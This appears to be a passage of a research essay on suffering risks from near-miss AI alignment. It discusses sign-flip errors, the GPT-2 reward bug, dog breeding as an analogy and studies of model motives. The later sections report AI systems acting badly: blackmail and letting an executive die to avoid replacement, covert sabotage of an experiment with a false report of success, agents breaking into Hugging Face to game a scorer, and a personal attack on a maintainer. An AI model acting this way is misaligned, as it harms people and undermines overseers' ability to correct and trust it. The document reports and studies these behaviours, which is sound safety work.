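An enemy can pressure an agent that cares about minds by threatening to harm them, but the agent's concern can also cause suffering without any enemy. A near miss is an attempt to give an AI human values that comes close but fails in a way that causes great suffering. An AI whose goals concern feeling beings might create a great many of them, and a small mistake in those goals could make their lives miserable.

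An AI whose goals nearly match human values could fill galaxies with minds, because creating minds would be one of its goals. An AI that aims only to make paperclips might create suffering workers or simulations, but only as many as help it make paperclips, since the resources they use can't go into paperclips. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, points out that when an AI's goals have nothing to do with feeling beings, the things it tries to maximise contain little suffering.

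### Two ways to miss

Brian Tomasik describes two simplified cases in an essay for Reducing Suffering. In the first, called SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, V, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray or a programming mistake then turns V into −V. Maximising −V means minimising V, so the AI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, death and whatever else people most want to avoid.

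In the second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

SignFlip resembles cruelty because the AI would lose something it wants if its victims vanished or stopped suffering. MisconfiguredMinds is closer to neglect. That AI would lose a great deal if its creatures vanished, but nothing if they stopped suffering and still met its definition of happiness. In the formula for K, SignFlip makes c negative. In MisconfiguredMinds, c is positive, but the AI misjudges w. If it counts a creature's welfare as +5 when the true figure is −5, it sees every extra creature as a gain.

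Tomasik expects far less suffering for the same resources in MisconfiguredMinds, because the AI isn't designing its creatures to suffer, though a universe full of mentally ill minds would still be terrible.

People sometimes make similar mistakes in written instructions. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email saying that hackers had tried to get into Podesta's account. One of them, Charles Delavan, replied that the email was "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate", and the attackers got into the account. A meaningless reply would have done less harm than this one, which was wrong by only two letters.

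The safest values to give an AI depend on which mistake its makers go on to commit.

| What the AI is told to care about | If the sign flips | If its idea of happiness is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness only | It prevents happiness but has no reason to create torment | It fills space with miserable minds |
| Happiness and suffering | It creates as much suffering as it can | It fills space with miserable minds |
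| Suffering only | It creates as much suffering as it can | It has no reason to create minds |

None of the three is safe against both mistakes. An AI told to care only about suffering could also be dangerous even if it worked as intended, because it could prevent all future suffering by ending all life.

In SignFlip, each new group that people come to care about becomes another group of victims. If people came to care about insects before building the AI, the inverted AI would torment ants and cockroaches too.

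### A one-in-a-million chance

Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why even a tiny chance of inverted values could matter. Suppose the future could hold at most 1,000,000 units of suffering, and that by default it will hold 1. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can then prevent at most 1 unit. But there is a probability p that the concern becomes inverted, in which case the AI adds 999,999 units.

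The expected saving is (1 − p) × 1, and the expected harm is p × 999,999. The two are equal when p is one in a million. When p is one in 100,000, the expected harm is about ten times the expected saving.

People who want more of something rare don't have this problem. If the default future contains a millionth of the happiness it could, an AI with the inverted goal can destroy only that millionth, while an AI that works as intended could add nearly all the rest.

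Nobody knows the real figures, and the break-even point depends on them. It would be one in a thousand if the default future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, and about one in ten million if a working AI removed only a tenth of the default suffering.

The calculation also attributes all of the danger to the added concern for suffering. Developers who give an AI human values will probably include a dislike of pain whether or not anyone campaigns for it, and inverting those values would be horrific anyway. Extra concern for suffering would then add less risk than calculated, though it could still widen the range of victims, as with the insects.

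Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering does more harm than good. Tomasik thinks wider concern is valuable because it helps produce researchers who study these problems, but is less sure that anyone should try to write that concern explicitly into an AI.

### Whether more alignment work helps

If nobody did alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, the first superintelligence might have a goal like making paperclips. The risk of a near miss would then be close to zero. It would also be zero if the work succeeded perfectly. Between these extremes there is some risk, so it must rise and then fall as the amount of work increases. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and raises the most somewhere in between.

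More alignment work would therefore increase near-miss risk if humanity hasn't reached the peak and reduce it if humanity is past it. The argument covers only the two ends of the curve, not the peak's location or height. Tomasik thinks research aimed at avoiding near misses would probably do more good than changing the total amount of alignment work.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone would build an AI whose values match human values almost perfectly but not completely. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they imagine an AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They argue that engineers able to build such an AI could almost certainly stop it from acting before they had finished aligning it. If so, the risk of a near miss may be low when alignment is almost perfect. Their argument applies less well to sign errors, because skilled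 people make those too.

They find looser matches easier to imagine, and offer the following examples as illustrations, not predictions. An AI might give people a small world and fulfil all their wishes, including spiteful and vengeful ones. Another might count nearly all life forms equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering. Tomasik gives two reasons why near misses might not be worse overall than AI systems with unrelated goals or with human values:

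- The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser would simulate them if the results were useful.
- Many near-miss AI systems might misunderstand what feeling is, and so create far fewer minds that can feel than an AI with human values would.

An AI that matched human values exactly could cause great suffering too. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a 2026 paper, warns that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in its moral failings. Gloor imagines an AI that gives everyone alive, including people who would enjoy seeing others hurt, a planet or galaxy to run without rules.

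Gloor thinks near misses may cause more suffering than uncontrolled AI. Tomasik has no firm opinion, but thinks SignFlip and more realistic cases like it could be bad enough to decide the question even if they are very unlikely. Without those cases, it is hard to say whether a universe of badly made minds would be worse than a universe of paperclips and the workers who made them.

### Dogs bred for their looks

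People have harmed some of the animals they love most by breeding them for appearance. Pugs and bulldogs have large heads, wide-set eyes and short muzzles, much like human babies. *Evaluation of a Treadmill-Based Submaximal Fitness Test in Pugs* describes these features as instinctively attractive to people. A shorter skull leaves less room for the soft tissue in the airway, and many flat-faced dogs develop a breathing disorder called brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). BOAS can make it hard for them to sleep, exercise or cope with heat, and severe cases can kill.

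In *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 898 dogs of 14 breeds in Britain. They listened to each dog's breathing before and after a three-minute run and compared the results with those of a 2016 study of the three most popular flat-faced breeds.

| Breed | Share of dogs with no sign of BOAS | Study |
|---|---|---|
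| Pug | 7% | 2016 |
| French bulldog | 10% | 2016 |
| Bulldog | 10.9% | 2016 |
| Pekingese | 10.9% | 2026 |
| Japanese Chin | 17.4% | 2026 |
| King Charles spaniel | 39.8% | 2026 |

Not all of the remaining dogs were struggling to breathe, and in the mildest cases the noise is audible only through a stethoscope. Owners volunteered their dogs, often at shows or health-testing days, so the sample may not represent pets in general. Other methods give lower figures for the three popular breeds. *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* (Proschowsky, Springer and colleagues, 2025) cites a British study that measured breathing in a special chamber and found about half of the dogs affected. In vets' records in England, the figure for upper airway disorders was 20% to 27%, but such records miss dogs whose owners think snoring and wheezing are normal.

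Owners who love their dogs don't reliably avoid flat-faced breeds. In a survey of 452 Danish owners of French bulldogs, Proschowsky and colleagues found that 30% reported breathing problems in their dog. More than half thought the breed less healthy than others, yet 64% thought their own dog healthier than most French bulldogs. One pug owner quoted in *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?* admitted that the breed's breathing problems weren't fair, but "wouldn't change him for the world".

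Sandøe, Kondrup and colleagues (2017), in *Why do people buy dogs with potential welfare problems*, surveyed 846 Danish owners of four small breeds. Among owners of Chihuahuas and Cavalier King Charles spaniels, those whose dogs had more health and behaviour problems felt closer to them. Nursing a sick dog may strengthen the bond, or devoted owners may notice more problems. But French bulldog owners whose dogs had many problems were less keen to buy the breed again.

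By the relief test, the dogs' suffering is a by-product. Owners would lose nothing if a pug kept its flat face and breathed freely, and most would be delighted. Breeders may be able to achieve this partly. Tomlinson and colleagues found that muzzle length explained only about 16% of the variation in whether dogs showed signs of BOAS. King Charles spaniels have some of the flattest faces, but are far more likely than Pekingese to breathe normally.

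Governments have begun to intervene. Since July 2025, Danish law has allowed people to breed from pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs only if the dogs have at most a mild form of the breathing disorder BOAS. The Danish Kennel Club had adopted the same standard in 2023, but only 11% of the French bulldogs registered in Denmark in 2024 had a pedigree from the club.

Compassion can also harm animals through the market it creates. Tomasik gives the example of mercy releases, a Buddhist tradition of freeing animals that would otherwise die. Some organisations now order birds in bulk for release, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again.

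### An AI that likes something about people

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master (2024)* quotes the remark and argues that people shouldn't want to be the pets of a superintelligence, even a friendly one. Another problem is that an owner may be fond of a pet for reasons that have little to do with how the pet feels.

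Suppose an AI likes the sound of human laughter. At first it might keep people happy, because happy people laugh more. But an AI able to redesign people might prefer to make them laugh constantly, whatever they felt, if that produced more laughter. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of change from an AI that wanted to preserve humans. Whether the altered people suffered would depend on what the AI changed and whether it also cared how they felt.

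Unlike an indifferent AI, this one would also have a reason to create more people, because it would want laughter for its own sake and need people as a means of producing it. Someone worried about suffering should therefore ask what an AI likes about people as well as whether it likes them.

The comparison with dogs is too pessimistic in one respect. Many buyers don't know how badly a breed suffers, or mistake the symptoms for charm, whereas a superintelligence would probably know exactly what its people felt. Breeders have to work with the dogs they have, but a superintelligence that cared even slightly about its people's welfare could look for a design that kept the laughter without the misery.

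The comparison is too hopeful in another respect, because pugs, like caged hens, have human allies who can press for change, while people ruled by a single AI might have no allies.

### The sign error in GPT-2

A real training run went wrong in roughly the way SignFlip describes. In 2019 OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Its prediction supplied the reward, r. Training subtracted a penalty, βD, from this reward, where D measured how far the model had drifted from its original way of writing and β set the penalty's strength. The penalty kept the model from getting high reward by writing cheerful nonsense.

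The intended score was r − βD, where r measured how much people liked the text and D measured how far it drifted from natural language. Reversing the whole score would give −r + βD, which rewards both disliked text and drift, and so usually produces gibberish. But according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a bug introduced during a code reorganisation also flipped the sign of the penalty a second time, making the score −r − βD. The model was therefore trained to write text that would get the lowest ratings, while keeping its English fluent.

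OpenAI had instructed its human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. OpenAI described the result as "maximally bad output" and suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop a production line, would have let any rater who saw something wrong halt the training.

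This GPT-2 model did exactly what its scoring rewarded, unlike later models that became broadly malicious after narrow training. It produced unwanted text so well because the team had carefully specified what they didn't want. But its output was only the worst text by the standards of one rating task, and it had no way to act on the world.

Participants in an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, disagreed about how much to conclude from the incident. One argued that a flipped sign would lead to torment only if the AI had a correct description of human values and everything else about it worked almost perfectly. With a flawed description, it would probably just use people for fuel and building material. Another thought developers would switch such a system off, because it wouldn't learn fast enough to stop them. This participant estimated a chance of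 less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed, since most such systems fail to learn.

The same participant considered the bug more plausible in an AI that already knew a great deal about the world before receiving its goal, but doubted that developers would build AI that way. Today's language models do learn a great deal before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so that doubt is now less reassuring. But developers still don't give them a complete formula for human values that one flipped sign could invert.

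Others in the discussion thought one in a million was still far too high for an outcome this bad. In Tomasik's example, one in a million is the break-even point. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented software failure precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that, so it makes more sense to look for designs in which a flipped sign couldn't lead to torment.

### Keeping designs away from fates worse than death

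Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that any design for a very capable AI should be far from every design that could have results worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He calls the risk of such results hyperexistential. "Far" means that no simple accident would turn one design into the other. An AI that maximises V breaks this rule, because a single changed sign would make it maximise −V.

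The same AI is also vulnerable to extortion, because its description of human values specifies the worst possible outcome, which is the most effective threat an enemy could make.

Any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its safeguards failed, so developers can't keep its design far from one that causes extinction. They can only prevent the failures. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17. Its design is very close to one that gives −34, and engineers simply make sure it gives 34. Torment is a much narrower outcome than extinction, because an AI has to aim at it specifically, so developers may be able to keep a design far from one that causes it.

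One apparent solution is to add a decoy to the AI's goal. Developers could give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W treats the existence of a piece of paper bearing one particular meaningless string of characters as the worst possible event. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to make the paper, much as Alice threatens to burn money when Bob's agent has a surrogate goal.

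The decoy fails because the AI has a reason to remove it. Nobody would write that string on paper except to exploit or invert W, so the AI would realise that the best way to stop people writing it is to build a successor that doesn't care about it. The successor would have only V, and flipping the sign of V would lead to torment again.

Yudkowsky considers repairing the decoy by choosing a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W wouldn't prevent such an event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. But the weight on W would need careful tuning, because it must be large enough for an inverted AI to prefer the decoy to torment, and a working AI must still be able to prevent the event easily, or it would neglect everything else.

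Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI's goals. Early systems would carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world that their operators hadn't approved. If people trained such a system on labelled examples, they could label both death and fates worse than death "bad". Flipping the goal's sign might then make the AI seek bad outcomes, but its goal would not distinguish fates worse than death from death itself.

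A goal with enough information to identify the best outcomes by human standards also has enough to identify the worst. Yudkowsky therefore argues that early systems shouldn't aim to learn human values in general. Gloor's proposal is less restrictive. Developers could still try to give an AI such a goal, but a simpler backup goal would take over if the first failed certain safety checks. Someone would have to choose those checks and make sure that the error they were meant to catch hadn't also disabled them.

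Language models make the separation harder because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including detailed accounts of torture and grief. Developers can't easily remove that knowledge, and a model needs much of it to understand what people want it to avoid. But a model could understand torture and still have goals that cover only its current task. Developers would therefore have to apply Yudkowsky's principle to the model's goals rather than its knowledge, and they would need some way to check what those goals are.

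## What current AI systems show about motives

Researchers cannot yet read a model's goals directly, so they infer them from what the model does, what it writes while reasoning, and how its behaviour changes when they alter its situation or training. On that evidence, instrumental harm best describes the misbehaviour they have examined most closely. Some models have also expressed hostility, mostly after researchers retrained them, but it is much harder to tell whether any wanted anyone to suffer.

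### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models would harm people to avoid replacement. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario. The researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

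Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and noted that real deployments usually offer other options. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

The threat worked through the engineer's fear of exposure, so the fear was a means, like a family's distress in a kidnapping. In a more extreme scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert and let an executive die when the executive planned to replace them and had goals that conflicted with theirs. This was elimination, because the models would have done just as well if the executive had never existed. Neither scenario let a model keep hurting someone after its position was safe, so neither could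 test for cruelty.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Some models justified the blackmail by writing that their survival came first. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements affected the decision. They ran the scenario on four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, and collected 20 cases of blackmail from each. They then removed one sentence at a time, had the model continue from that point 100 times, and compared the outcomes. If the same idea came back later, they removed it again.

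Statements about survival were the easiest to get rid of. The models stopped mentioning survival after about one to four removals, and then behaved much as before. If the probability of blackmail were otherwise 50%, an effect of the size Macar and colleagues measured would change it by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan for the blackmail had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the model's statements about survival look more like a rationalisation than a cause of its choice. But removing such a statement from the model's reasoning doesn't change the scenario, which still includes a plan to replace the model. A drive to avoid replacement could therefore affect the choice without appearing in the written reasoning.

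Other results do point to self-preservation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement shared their goals. The paper suggests that a model trained to comply may only be appeasing the people who control it, and may turn to coercion when they threaten it. It also notes that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real, and argues that a model pursuing fixed goals wouldn't do this. But a model with fixed goals could show the same pattern if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

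In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's explanation. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a drama and did what its original training text, including science fiction, had taught it to expect of an AI. Claude's safety training at the time, they say, consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very few tasks in which it acted on its own. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

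The team reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's intended values and fiction about AI characters who behave well, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

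According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation, meaning that none of them blackmails anyone in it. But whatever caused the blackmail may still be present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

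### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused harm outside a simulation. OpenAI was running them on a cybersecurity benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI initially reported that the agents' goal was to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

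Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for a different reason, which was to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, a check that OpenAI was not in fact running.

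The investigators had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag their reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
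| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. None of the tags describes a wish to harm Hugging Face or its users. By the two tests, this was instrumental use, because the agents would have lost a source of information if Hugging Face had vanished, but would have lost nothing if the break-in had not damaged it.

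Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But such doubts rarely stopped the agents. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents showed much more concern for one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. So an AI system can cooperate generously with its own kind while giving very little weight to outsiders' interests, as people often do.

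The motive finding warrants caution. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags closely, and they couldn't rerun the main model to test what it would have done in other circumstances. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI could redact the findings, and that the investigators relied on an AI model that had played a small part in the attack. One commenter quoted a footnote saying that an AI analyst had failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

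### Harm from concern, and a personal attack

Some models have misbehaved in ways that look more like concern than indifference. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI laboratory that planned to remove the parts of a model's internal processing linked to introspection. The agent running the experiment had objected that the model would no longer be able to say it withdrew its consent, and a manager had overruled the agent.

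Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it made the procedure do nothing and then reported success. Only one of the 11 other models interfered secretly, in a single run, but most of them sometimes blocked or changed the work and told the team.

These models appeared to give some positive weight to another AI's interests and to override people to protect it. They may simply have been continuing the part the scenario gave them, since the agent found the objection in messages it had supposedly written earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produced failures, so their figures don't show how common such behaviour is.

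Lynch and colleagues also discuss a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, after he rejected code it had submitted. They describe the attack as an attempt to force him to reverse the decision. If they are right, the agent harmed his reputation as a means to that end. But an agent that wanted revenge could have published the same article, as could one imitating the angry posts that people write after a rejection. It would help to know whether the agent would have stopped if he had given in, because an agent that only wanted its code accepted would have had no reason to continue.

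### Hostility after training on insecure code

The clearest signs of malice come from a fine-tuning experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. In 2025, they trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The examples contained no hostile language and had nothing to do with ethics or politics.

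A model fine-tuned to write insecure code did so more than 80% of the time, according to a summary by Nature Asia. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Nature Asia adds that it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

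*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect did not appear in two controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, such as code a user had requested for a security class. Flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to make a model hostile. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, since someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program without warning probably means harm.

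Later work found similar effects from other kinds of training, including training on bad medical advice. Models that learn to cheat for a higher score in training can also become more broadly misaligned. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that ordinary safety training left up to 70% of the misalignment in place in such models.

A statement that AI should enslave humanity is weak evidence of cruelty, because it expresses a wish for power rather than for suffering, and the model gives up nothing by writing it. A stronger test would resemble the noise-blast experiment in which students had to do boring work before they could hurt a harmless opponent. If a model repeatedly gave up part of its own score to make another being suffer, and gained nothing else by it, that would be much better evidence of a negative c.

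### Personality questionnaires and an "evil" direction

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to produce malicious traits more directly. They fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer personality questionnaires as someone with an extreme form of psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (the "dark triad") would. Each training example was a statement and an answer of "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", and the Machiavellian set had only 36 examples.

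They then gave the models different questionnaires and a set of moral dilemmas.

| Measure | Original models | Machiavellian training | Psychopathic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score, out of 5 | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| Endorsed harm that neither moral rules nor the consequences would justify | 22.3% | 54% | 50.2% |
| Endorsed harm that would bring a better overall result | 49.6% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
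| Appropriate feelings about others' pain, out of 5 | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 |

The last row comes closest to measuring sadism, because a low score reflects reactions such as joy at another's pain. It is also the easiest result to explain away, because developers had trained the models to choose the darkest answer on one set of questionnaires, and it isn't surprising that they did the same on another. The dilemmas are better evidence that the training had a broader effect, though the models still only had to pick an option. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had become poor at following ordinary instructions.

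Other researchers have looked for such traits inside models. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for finding what they called persona vectors. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions not to be. They then averaged its internal activity in each condition and took the difference:

v = average activity when evil − average activity when not evil

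Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity made its answers more malicious. Training that made a model more malicious also tended to shift its activity in the direction of v, so developers could use v to spot harmful training data. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was most active on text from morally dubious characters and helped control emergent misalignment.

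Both findings help detect malice, but they can't yet distinguish between the motives in this report. Chen's team described the evil trait as seeking to harm and manipulate people and make them suffer, out of malice and hatred, so a direction found from that description mixes cruelty with spite and a readiness to manipulate. It also shows how a model produces malicious text, which doesn't establish that the model has a lasting goal.

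### Bundles of traits

One explanation for these results is that a model learns traits in groups. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* defines a persona as a collection of correlated traits. In novels and news reports, people who sabotage strangers often also lie, gloat and want power, so a model trained on human writing learns that these traits go together. Training that strengthens one of them can then strengthen the others.

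A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how this could explain the experiment with insecure code. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% chance that the assistant it is imitating is malicious. A malicious assistant inserts a hidden flaw half the time, and an ordinary one does so by mistake 1% of the time. After one flawed example, the chance that the assistant is malicious rises to about 34%. But if the user asked for flawed code for a class, both kinds of assistant would write it equally often, so the chance would stay at 1%.

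This matters for suffering because developers might accidentally strengthen a malicious persona. A model that learned spite from competitive training might also become sadistic if the two traits tend to occur together in human writing. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it would prefer misaligned AI systems to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. The same mechanism could also spread good traits, which may be why fiction about well-behaved AI characters reduced blackmail.

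This explanation fits models that mostly imitate human writing, but nobody knows how long it will remain useful. Developers now also train models heavily on long tasks and reward success, which may produce motives unlike any human character's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved more as if they were desperate to pass a test than as if they wanted to do harm.

### Playing a role

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models are malicious. A model might produce cruel text because it fits the situation, with no goal that lasts beyond it, just as an actor can play Iago without hating Othello. The effect of the AI's name on Claude's behaviour supports this view, and so does the fact that the model trained on insecure code answered most questions normally.

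Whether a system was playing a role or truly wanted its victim to suffer would make no difference to the victim while the role lasted. A model with access to email can send a blackmail threat whether it "means" it or not, and a powerful system acting the part of a torturer could create real suffering. Afterward, a system with a settled wish for suffering would look for ways to continue and would resist correction. One that was playing a role might stop when the context changed, but it might also start again in a situation nobody had tested.

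### Whether models hide malice

Lulla and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress a psychopathic persona without removing the structures behind it. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, provide some evidence against hidden malice. They asked models to judge the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services nobody provided. Human participants thought the doctor wanted, to some extent, to harm or embarrass the colleague, but models rated this motive much lower.

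In a similar story about an insurance company, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B.

The model's low rating for malice could mean that it recognised malice without reporting it, or that it didn't recognise any. To find out which, Wu and Shi trained a simple classifier to detect each motive in the model's internal activity just before it answered. The internal signal for malice was about as weak as the rating, so the model didn't seem to be underreporting malice. But its ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than its internal activity indicated.

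The model could still recognise malice when given evidence of it. After Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that the employee had a grudge, it named a malicious motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. This fits the fine-tuning experiments, in which malice was absent by default but fine-tuning easily brought it out.

The study concerns the motives that models attribute to others, which may have little to do with their own, and its internal measurements come from a single small model. But four recent Claude models and several older models, including two from OpenAI, showed the same charitable pattern in their ratings. This matters for investigations in which AI systems read the records, because an AI analyst with this bias might overlook malice unless an agent stated it openly. The absence of a wish to harm among the Hugging Face motives is therefore slightly less reassuring than it looks.

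### How models weigh animals' interests

Models that respond charitably to a whistleblower don't necessarily do the same for animals. In 2025 Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues published AnimalHarmBench, a set of 4,350 questions about situations that could affect animals. AI judges assess whether each answer would increase or decrease the risk of harm. The results differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal.

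Another 2025 study, *Speciesism in AI* by Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, compared AI models with people. The models could usually tell when a statement discriminated against animals because of their species, but they rarely condemned it. They expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did, but more often chose to save one human over several animals. They also often justified harming farm animals while refusing to justify harming other animals, much like the shoppers who say they care about hens but buy eggs from caged ones.

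The study also suggests that models may give more weight to mental capacity than to species. When a human and an animal had equal capacities, the models showed no preference between them, and they tended to favour an animal described as more capable than the human. A superintelligence that applied the same ranking might put itself well above people. But deciding whom to save in an emergency is very different from deciding whom to exploit, and an agent that would save others before people could still give people some protection from exploitation.

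Some indirect evidence supports the campaigner Sam Tucker's view that an AI's attitude to animals would carry over to people. Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber found in 2019 that people who are more prejudiced against animals also tend to be more racist and sexist. If models learn related traits together, they could pick up this connection too. But the controls in the insecure-code experiment suggest that the effect would depend on what the training text implies about its author. Most people who defend eating meat are not hostile to other people, so a model might learn their view of pigs without learning contempt for anyone weaker than itself.

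Neither of the two studies of animals' interests tested this. Researchers could test it directly by training one model on arguments for using animals and another on unrelated arguments of similar quality. They could then compare the models' answers to questions about how a far more capable AI should treat people, and the models' behavior when given power over simpler AI systems.

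## Priorities for those who put suffering first

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. DiGiovanni describes several versions. In the mildest, suffering counts for more, so an act that causes a lot of it is acceptable only if it also does much more good. Negative utilitarians may give the worst suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness could justify causing more of it. Others hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral, though they can still care a great deal about the happiness of people who already exist.

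All of these people would want to avoid extinction, exploitation and deliberate torment by an AI, but their time and money are limited, so they have to decide which to work on preventing first.

### A comparison with invented numbers

In many technical fields, "risk" means the statistically expected harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That is the harm an outcome would do, multiplied by its probability. Someone choosing what to work on also needs to know how much difference the work would make. The suffering that an effort prevents is then

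B = p × N × t × s × d

where p is the probability of the outcome, N the number of victims alive at any time, t how many years it lasts, s its severity, and d the fraction of the risk that the effort removes. A severity of 1 stands for severe suffering, such as starving to death, so the result is in years of severe suffering.

Apart from the size of the human population, every input in this table is invented.

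| | Extinction | Exploitation | Deliberate torment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Victims at any time | 8 billion people | 1 trillion digital minds | 10 billion digital minds |
| Duration | 6 months | 1 million years | 1 million years |
| Severity | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Suffering if it happens | 4 billion years | 10^17 years | 10^17 years |
| Expected suffering | 800 million years | 10^15 years | 10^13 years |
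| Fraction of the risk removed | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Suffering prevented | 8,000 years | 10 billion years | 1 billion years |

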